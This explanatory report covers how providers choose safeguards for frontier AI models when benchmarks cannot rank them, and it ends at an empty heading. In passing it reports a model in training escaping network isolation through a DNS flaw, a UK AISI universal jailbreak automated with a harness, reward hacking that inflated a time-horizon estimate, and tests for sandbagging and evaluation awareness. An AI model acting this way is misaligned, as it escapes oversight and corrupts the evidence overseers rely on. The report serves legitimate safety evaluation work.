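# Choosing Safeguards for Frontier AI Models When Benchmarks Cannot Rank Their Providers

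## Models, deployments and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its provider is the company that develops it and offers it to users, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A cloud company that only serves another firm's model is a host. Providers and outside researchers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, includes LAB-Bench and SWE-bench among the common ones. LAB-Bench tests models on practical biology research tasks, and SWE-bench tests them on fixing real software problems.

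A benchmark score describes how a model performs in a test, but the harm from its use also depends on who may use it, which tools it has, what it may do without asking, which requests a filter blocks and who watches the logs. The provider decides these things, and together with the model version they make up a deployment configuration. A safeguard is any measure around a model that lowers the chance or severity of harm from its use. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

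### One model in three deployments

A provider might have a model that is good at finding security flaws in software and first offer it as a public chatbot. Anyone with an account can paste in code and get text back. A filter screens each request and reply for attack work, and the provider keeps logs and can close an account. Somebody who gets a working exploit past the filter still has to carry out the attack themselves.

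The provider then sells the same model as an agent with network access. The model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its score on any question-and-answer benchmark are the same, but the harness, the software around the model, has changed and now lets it open web pages, run code and log in to servers with a customer's credentials. A mistake, or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, can lead to an action on somebody's machine before a person has read anything. The provider can still watch the agent and stop it.

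Finally the provider publishes the weights for download. A user can now run the model on private hardware, without the provider's filters, logs or account checks, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. The provider cannot recall the copies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a research organisation that tests frontier models, includes the caveat that deployment safeguards work only while the developer securely holds the weights. This applies to theft as well as publication, which is why providers pair their rules on use with rules on guarding the weights.

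Smaller changes matter too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes classifiers among its protections against misuse in biology and chemistry. These are separate models that screen conversations, and trusted users can be exempted from them. A vetted laboratory with an exemption has a more useful and more dangerous tool than the public has, although both use a model with the same weights.

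The same holds inside the companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, and OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk. The summary also reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get around its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Officially, that model had no internet access, so descriptions of deployments need to be checked against the real ones.

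### From test to release decision

Many providers have published a frontier safety policy, which commits them to test their models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. Usually, the provider compares a model's test results with a capability threshold, determines which safeguard that threshold requires, and then makes a decision on release.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of testing, in rising order of cost and strength of evidence. In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model with one already evaluated. If it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer earlier judged safe to release, the developer can stop testing there. In a bottleneck assessment, testers look for the skill that experts believe holds attackers back; if that skill is laboratory technique, they test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols.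 In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe stand-in for a whole sequence of steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success rates is the estimate of how much the model helps. All three depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, because a low score may reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability.

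Providers then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, and METR reprints the thresholds for each. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once connected to equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

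Choosing the safeguards is a separate task. OpenAI's procedure is to list the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment, find safeguards for each, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. The procedure starts from the deployment, so the same model can need different safeguards as a chatbot and as an agent. Some Frontier Model Forum members prescribe a set of safeguards at each threshold, while others require a second assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place.

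People make the final decision to deploy a model. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides, which includes accepting any residual risk. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body must find adequate before external deployment. xAI relies more on numbers. In the policy that METR quotes, the company accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark is below 1 in 2. Numerical limits are easy to check, but a model that is dishonest in 49 cases out of 100 would meet the MASK limit.

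The chain is seldom as clean as the documents suggest, because test results are not always conclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI was assessing Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI acted on that doubt, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported later that month that many Astra-related and cyber-related research workloads would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

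### What twelve policies share

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety policy of this kind, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

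METR counted nine elements across the twelve policies, first in March 2025 and again in December.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Policies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
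| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

All the companies' policies include deployment safeguards, but fewer include the steps that come before and after them. Three companies set no capability threshold, so their policies don't specify when safeguards must become stronger. Five don't commit to full elicitation, so a reassuring test score could mean either that the model lacks a capability or that the test failed to bring it out.

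The counts also give weak and strong commitments equal weight. Under conditions for halting deployment, METR includes xAI's numerical limits, Amazon's promise not to deploy a model past a critical threshold until adequate safeguards exist, and a remark by Naver that "in theory" some systems should not be deployed. Even when two companies have a threshold for the same danger, they can measure from different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

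Two of the twelve policies have changed considerably since METR's count. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, and four more versions followed by 8 July. Version 3.4 still links thresholds to mitigations, in a table with rows for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyber operations, which METR listed among the threats in the older version, have no separate row. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies do not. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic unconditionally to pausing training if security fell short, whereas some commitments to delay now depend on what competitors have built. METR's entry for Anthropic under halting conditions is therefore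 out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI was revising its policies for much of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that, as The Free Press Journal noted, largely date from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes making the decision earlier, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. METR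 quoted the other ten policies as they stood in December 2025, so its quotations need checking against the current text before anyone relies on them.

### Three questions that need different evidence

When people argue about a powerful model, they tend to conflate three questions: whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it is more dangerous than a rival's model, and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

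Evaluators determine whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing it against a written description. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on its own evaluations and input from experts, so the conclusion did not depend on other companies. A relative assessment does involve a comparison, but with a reference model whose risk has already been assessed, which can be the provider's own previous model.

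To compare how dangerous two providers' models are, evaluators need to measure both on the same scale, under the same test conditions, and with equal effort to elicit their capabilities. Published scores seldom meet these requirements. Testing a single model, however extensively, is not enough to rank providers.

Whether safeguards suffice depends on the deployment and on who might attack it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He runs Anthropic and has an interest in that view, but his competitors' policies rest on the same premise. Amazon, for example, commits to re-evaluating a model after applying safeguards to see whether malicious actors could still reliably elicit the dangerous capability. The relevant evidence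 is a record of attempts to break the specific protections around a specific model, and a rival's score is not part of that record.

If two providers each have a model past the same biological threshold, both models need safeguards, even if nobody can tell which is more capable. Testers can examine each provider's safeguards separately. If a reliable ranking later put one model clearly second, that model would still be past the threshold, and its filter would block as many dangerous requests as before. Ranking first on a capability benchmark is also no evidence that a provider's safeguards are poor.

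A shared measure of capability would still be useful. In December 2026, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that OpenAI's leaders had called for industry-wide thresholds and shared measures of capability, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Each developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past a threshold. Every company's models would be measured on the same scale, but the duty to demonstrate safeguards would depend on a model's distance from the threshold, regardless of how it ranks against competitors.

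### Three families of measures

Access controls are rules, and the means of enforcing them, that decide who may use which functions of a model. Limits on release and use restrict how widely a provider makes a model available and what anyone may do with it, for instance by withholding the weights or by keeping an agent off the open internet. Replication is a fresh test, by someone other than the original tester, of the claim on which a safeguard decision rests. (The "autonomous replication" in some safety policies is something else, a model's ability to copy itself to other machines.)

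Access controls and limits reduce risk directly by keeping some people from using a dangerous function or by restricting what the model can act on. Replication improves the evidence that providers and governments use to choose these safeguards. If a second team finds that a filter misses far more dangerous requests than the provider reported, the model does not become safer until somebody tightens the filter or narrows access. A second test can also show that the first overstated the danger and that the provider is withholding a useful function from people who could use it safely.

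## Why test scores do not rank providers

When a provider releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of rival models. The organisations that produced the scores may have used different software, spending limits and marking rules, so the table may not be a reliable ranking.

Few benchmark scores can be checked against a second party's result. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of these groups (51.9%) their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Across all pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was 7.2%. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so chance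 may explain some of the 94 cases.

The details that would settle a disagreement are usually missing too. Reuel and colleagues looked for the settings needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting. Among 180 pairs reported by both a developer and an outsider, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

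### What a test is meant to show

Even a fully documented score can measure something other than what the reader needs to know. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims that a tester might want to support: that a model has a certain capability, that one model outperforms another, and that a model's safeguards can withstand an attack.

To find a model's strongest capability, testers give it the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, all of which they can tune to that one model. If its score is still rising at the largest budget they can provide, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Decisions about capability thresholds need this kind of evidence because attackers won't restrict themselves to a standard harness.

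In a controlled comparison, testers keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for every model, and use either one shared harness or a small set chosen beforehand. METR does this when it measures time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model can complete with a given reliability. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models. However, a shared harness may lack a feature one model depends on. The test can then show which model does better in that harness and still understate what either could do.

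Safeguard testers mount the strongest attack that a particular kind of adversary could manage within a set budget. UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models, did this with GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn and after each block. Had they used only simple prompting, they could have missed how severe the attack became once it was automated.

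One experiment can't easily serve all three purposes. If testers give each model its own best harness, they can't tell whether the model or the harness caused a difference in scores, and OpenAI asks them to label the result as a comparison of systems. Refusals can hide a model's capabilities if testers leave its safeguards on, but a test with the safeguards off doesn't show how well they work.

OpenAI has a stake in this advice. It asks outside testers to run its models in Codex, at least as a baseline, and a harness that suits its models will tend to raise their scores. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, a higher score counts against the provider, and the reasons for using a strong harness apply equally to every company's models.

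### Harness and token budget

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, measured how much the harness affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software repair benchmark. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weights model from China, by up to 15. Two equally capable models could therefore score 10 points apart if each provider used its own harness. No standard correction would fix this, because the effect varies by model and is especially large for weaker ones.

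The gap was wider for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. Comparing the higher score with a rival's result on the standard harness would credit Astra with 37 points that came from the change of harness.

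Context management matters because a long task produces more text than a model can easily keep track of. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, when the harness used compaction. Compaction preserves the relevant parts of the record as a run gets longer.

The token budget limits how much text a model may process and produce in an attempt. In one UK AISI cyber range evaluation, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A model's score at 10 million tokens therefore isn't comparable to a rival's score at 100 million.

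Equal token budgets don't make scores comparable either, because models differ in price and an attacker can try again. OpenAI recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost per success. Suppose one model succeeds in 10% of attempts at $50 each and another succeeds in 40% of attempts at $400 each. A success costs $500 on average with the first model and $1,000 with the second, so the model with the lower score is cheaper for an attacker.

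### Access route and scoring

Testers usually reach a model over the internet, through its provider or a host, and the connection can affect the score. Epoch AI ran several open-weights models through different hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts returned errors, empty replies or truncated replies, and some had lower output limits than they advertised. In one case, the right reasoning setting did not get from OpenRouter, an intermediary service, to Amazon Bedrock, and OpenAI's gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

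Epoch AI does not normally count errors as wrong answers, as it did in this experiment, so its published scores should vary less. It also found that hosts served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, but governments and customers want results soonest for new models.

The programming interface also affects scores. MiniMax, a Chinese provider, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated customers. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both figures come from companies with an interest in getting developers to use their interfaces.

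A model's score can depend on which software package runs the test and scores the answers. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one small open-weights model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. The highest and lowest scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias.

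The packages measured different things, however. For example, one compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer, while another compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. Each package also drew its own 300 questions. Li and colleagues therefore take the gap as evidence that tests with the same name are not equivalent, and they do not estimate how much each difference contributed to it.

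The main experiment tested whether ordinary evaluation choices could reverse a ranking within a single harness. It compared three open-weights models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, varying the prompt, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. On XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, all six possible orderings of the three models appeared among 48 configurations. On TruthfulQA, 47.9% of the configurations reversed the majority ranking of the least stable pair of models.

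Part of that instability came from mixing scoring methods. The share of pairs that reversed fell to 36.1% when the models had to write out their answers, and no pair reversed when the researchers scored only the probabilities of fixed answers. The experiment shows that reversals happen among small models of similar size, but it gives no estimate of how often they happen among frontier models.

An easy answer format can also hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a virology test that OpenAI used on o3. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

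Faulty tasks make some scores too low and others too high. A wrong answer key or a missing file makes a capable model fail, and a solution left in a repository's history lets a model pass without solving the task.

### Misleading successes and failures

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, or when an agent finds them online during the test. The score then partly reflects memory or search. Providers train on different data, so contamination does not raise every model's score equally. OpenAI advises testers to use private or new tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before attempting it. For agents with web access, testers also have to keep a list of blocked sites up to date.

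Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose one model could solve 80 of 100 cyber tasks but refuses 30 of those, while another solves 60 and refuses none. The first model scores 50 and the second scores 60, even though the first is more capable. A user who got past its refusals would have the stronger tool. OpenAI wants reports to state how many results were affected by refusals, which would at least let readers see the problem.

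Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut in the task or the scoring. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR disallowed them. A ranking could use either number, depending on whether anyone had read the transcripts. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not regard the figures as robust.

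Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The model might behave better than in ordinary use, or it might deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to believe that high scores could lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task.

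Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps. It found at least moderate signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to sandbag, and in none of the comparison samples. The test gave little evidence of sandbagging, but a model may perform honestly because it suspects a test. An evaluator without the traces would have seen only the near-perfect scores. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to traces since GPT-5. Unless other providers give testers similar access, a clean result for their models may rest on weaker evidence than one for OpenAI's.

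### Sampling error

Even a well-run test uses a limited number of questions or attempts. Suppose a model answers 77% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 0.030. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points, so the plausible range is 71% to 83%.

The margin of error on the difference between two such scores is wider, at about 8 points if the models answer separate sets of questions. If both answer the same questions, testers can usually narrow the margin by comparing the results item by item. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Epoch AI saw this kind of noise with gpt-oss, which averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under various prompts and temperatures. The differences were not statistically significant.

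This calculation treats the benchmark as a sample from a larger population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on that population from accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. The 6-point margin applies to accuracy on the population. Accuracy on the fixed set is uncertain because the model might answer differently if it took the test again. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how evaluators can separate these sources of variation and estimate the difficulty of each question.

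Tests of agents often have far fewer data points. In May 2026, UK AISI reported results from a simulated attack on a network. A checkpoint (saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by chance. There are 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among 20 runs. In 62,120 of them, one model gets at least six successes and the other gets three or fewer, so the probability is 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. The higher-scoring model would have needed nine successes in ten, against the other's three, for the p-value to fall below the usual 0.05.

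The result shows that both models can complete the attack, which is what matters for a threshold. Ten runs per model are too few to tell whether the models are equal, and the number of runs a replication needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect.

### Attack success rates

Safety scores have all these problems and also depend on an attacker and a judge. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates can be meaningfully compared if they are valid estimates of comparable quantities.

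Published studies often allow different numbers of tries for the attacks they compare, so the success rates measure different things. For example, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weights model from Meta. With their own method, they drw 392 responses to each request (eight from each of 49 settings) and chose the most promising one. With the rival method, they optimised the attack and then drew a single response. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival.

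The extra tries could account for much of that gap. If a request has a 1% chance of working on any one try, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition on its own by sending 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. A provider that reports one try per request will therefore look much safer than one that reports the worst result from 50.

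The judge, often another AI model, introduces a separate error. It misses some harmful responses and wrongly flags some harmless ones. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught × α) + (share of harmless responses flagged × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems whose measured attack success rates differ by 14 points. Half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Working backwards through the formula gives the judge's error rates.

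| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges frequently mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers therefore need to check a judge's accuracy on each provider's model, even when they use the same judge for all of them.

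The requests themselves may be poor measures of safety, because a model can lose safety points for giving a useful answer that the providers' rules allow. One of the 160 requests asks how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of those rules. For the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, would be borderline in seven, and would be clearly acceptable in two.

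Attack tests are still valuable for finding weaknesses. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the overall success rate, and the provider can then work on fixing it.

### What a fair comparison can tell

Some comparisons are sound despite these errors. If one tester runs every model on the same unseen tasks with the same budget, many of the differences described above disappear, and a large enough gap in scores will exceed the remaining noise.

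For example, one tester used one reasoning setting for MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from drug research. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. With 99 problems, the margin of error on each of the top three scores could be as much as 7 or 8 points, so their order means little. Chance is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol is almost 24 points behind the next model. But all four models are OpenAI's, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test conditions would suit another provider's models equally well.

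The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a set of harder tasks still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. Comparing models only on such tasks would be more informative than comparing averages that include questions every model can answer.

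Testers can also combine many benchmarks into one index. Sampling errors on separate sets of questions partly cancel out, so an index can separate models that any single benchmark would leave tied. But combining results does not remove errors common to every test, such as those that arise when a harness handles one provider's models badly.

Governments have begun to build tests with some of these properties. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing and standards centre at NIST, developed DualChem with Scale AI, which published it in October 2026. It has 600 expert-written chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the approximately 30 frontier models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate,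 and the best reached about 67%.

With 600 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 4 points, so DualChem can distinguish a leading model from a typical one but can't reliably separate two leading models a point or two apart. Scale also found that models answered most questions even when they identified a possible harmful use, and that whether they answered did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. These figures come from Scale itself, which builds tests as a business.

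DualChem measures a model's own accuracy, not how much the model helps a person. In a trial on biology tasks, reported in *llm novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without one (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's own score may overstate the help a novice gets from it. Neither DualChem nor the trial tested whether people could carry out the work in a laboratory. DualChem's accuracy scores also do not measure how well a provider's filters would stop a determined attacker, which requires testing the deployed filters.

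In July 2026, NIST launched a broader platform, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which offers voluntary testing on blind data in a closed environment to reduce the risk of contamination. According to NIST (2026), participants learn how their models perform relative to others on the same data and metrics. This is close to a controlled comparison, at least among the providers that volunteer. But the first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a government could not use the rankings to judge whether a model can attack a network.

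## Choosing a safeguard without a ranking

A government that cannot tell which of two models is more capable can still decide how to restrict each. It needs to know what harm a particular deployment could cause, how likely the model is to have the necessary ability, and which measures would help prevent that harm.

### From the harm to the measure

Suppose a provider plans to sell an agent that maintains its customers' software. The agent can log in to servers, run commands and open web pages, and in tests it has exploited some known security flaws. Its published benchmark scores are close to those of a rival's agent, and which agent scores higher depends on the harness.

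The provider starts by naming a harm and the actor who would cause it. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because no single measure would prevent them all. The provider could instead name a criminal group using the agent to break into hospitals' unpatched servers, or the agent itself attacking a system outside its task without anyone asking it to. OpenAI considers separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models, which cause harm on their own.

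The provider then writes down the deployment configuration, including the customers, the agent's permissions and the people who watch the logs. Evidence from one configuration may not hold in another. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its cyber results for GPT-6 Astra reflect the access available through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, not the default version. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also calls for a new assessment when a major change, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights, makes the old one inapplicable.

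Next, the provider asks whether the evidence can rule out the dangerous capability, since a low score often isn't enough. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get from a model, because harnesses and prompting methods keep improving. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, testers have to overcome that or use a conservative upper estimate of its real performance. The maintenance agent has already exploited known flaws, so whether the rival's agent is better or worse, the provider can't rule out that its own would help the criminal group.

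The provider can now list the points at which a measure could interrupt the harm.

| Point in the attack | Measure | Against a criminal user | Against an agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an account | Identity checks | Can help | No effect |
| Asking for an exploit | Refusals and filters | Can help | Little effect |
| Reaching the target | Fixed list of addresses the agent may contact | Can help | Can help |
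| Continuing the attack | Monitoring that stops the run | Can help | Can help |

Each measure needs its own evidence, since a successful test of the filter doesn't show that the identity checks keep criminals out. For malicious users, OpenAI's framework lists three claims a provider might try to support: users can't get the dangerous help, monitors will catch those who do before the harm grows too large, and the people with access won't misuse it.

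The residual risk depends on whether the measures miss the same attacks. Suppose the filter misses 10% of attacks and the monitor misses 20%. If they fail independently, 2% of attacks get past both. But a disguise that gets an attack past the filter may also get it past the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every attack that the filter misses, and 10% get through, which is five times the estimate from multiplying the two failure rates.

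The provider also needs a limit to compare the residual risk with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. But outsiders can't check a company's decision against a limit it hasn't stated.

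Finally, the provider decides in advance which findings would make it tighten or relax the measures. Stelling and colleagues recommend if-then pairs, where if an indicator of danger reaches a set level, an indicator of protection must reach a matching level. The provider of the maintenance agent could commit to cutting off network access if a tester finds a jailbreak that works across many requests. It could also commit to allowing more network addresses if two outside teams, using full elicitation, fail to get the agent to attack a realistic simulated network.

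Setting these conditions early makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result just before a launch. Most of the twelve policies leave room for such reinterpretation, with phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Conditions for relaxing a measure also matter, because without them a precaution adopted under uncertainty can stay in place after the uncertainty is resolved.

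### The break-even rule

Often the evidence neither establishes the capability nor rules it out, and the provider still has to decide whether a measure is worth its cost. A simple calculation can help. Let p be the probability that the capability is present, L the expected loss if it is present and unguarded, r the share of that loss the measure prevents, and C the cost of the measure, including the legitimate use it blocks.

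Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, and the provider also pays C. The measure therefore pays when prL is greater than C, or:

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a measure costs 10 units and prevents 60% of the loss L, the break-even probability is 10 / (0.6 × 100), or about 0.17, when L is 100, and 10 / (0.6 × 20), or about 0.83, when L is 20.

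If one evaluator puts p at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.6, they should still make the same two decisions.

| | L = 100 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Net benefit if p = 0.2 | 2.0 | −7.6 |
| Net benefit if p = 0.6 | 26.0 | −2.8 |
| Decision | Adopt | Do not adopt |

The two values of L could describe the same model in different deployments, with the higher value for an agent that has access to hospital servers and the lower one for a chatbot without tools. The same safeguard can then be worthwhile for the agent and wasteful for the chatbot, even though p is the same for both.

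Better measurement matters only when the range of plausible values for p includes the break-even point. If L were 50, the break-even probability would be 0.33, and the evaluators would disagree about what to do. A test that narrowed their range could then settle the decision.

The value of a test also depends on how far it could move p. At L = 100, a test that only narrows the range from 0.2–0.6 to 0.3–0.5 would not change the decision, but one that could prove the capability absent could save the cost of the measure. If p is 0.4, a perfect test has a 60% chance of saving 10 units, so the provider should pay at most 6 units for it, and less for a real, imperfect test.

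A ranking usually does little to narrow the estimate of p. Knowing that a rival's model scores three points higher helps in assessing this model's dangerous capabilities only if somebody has established what the rival's model can do. Even then, the gap may come from the harness or chance.

### When the loss is a guess

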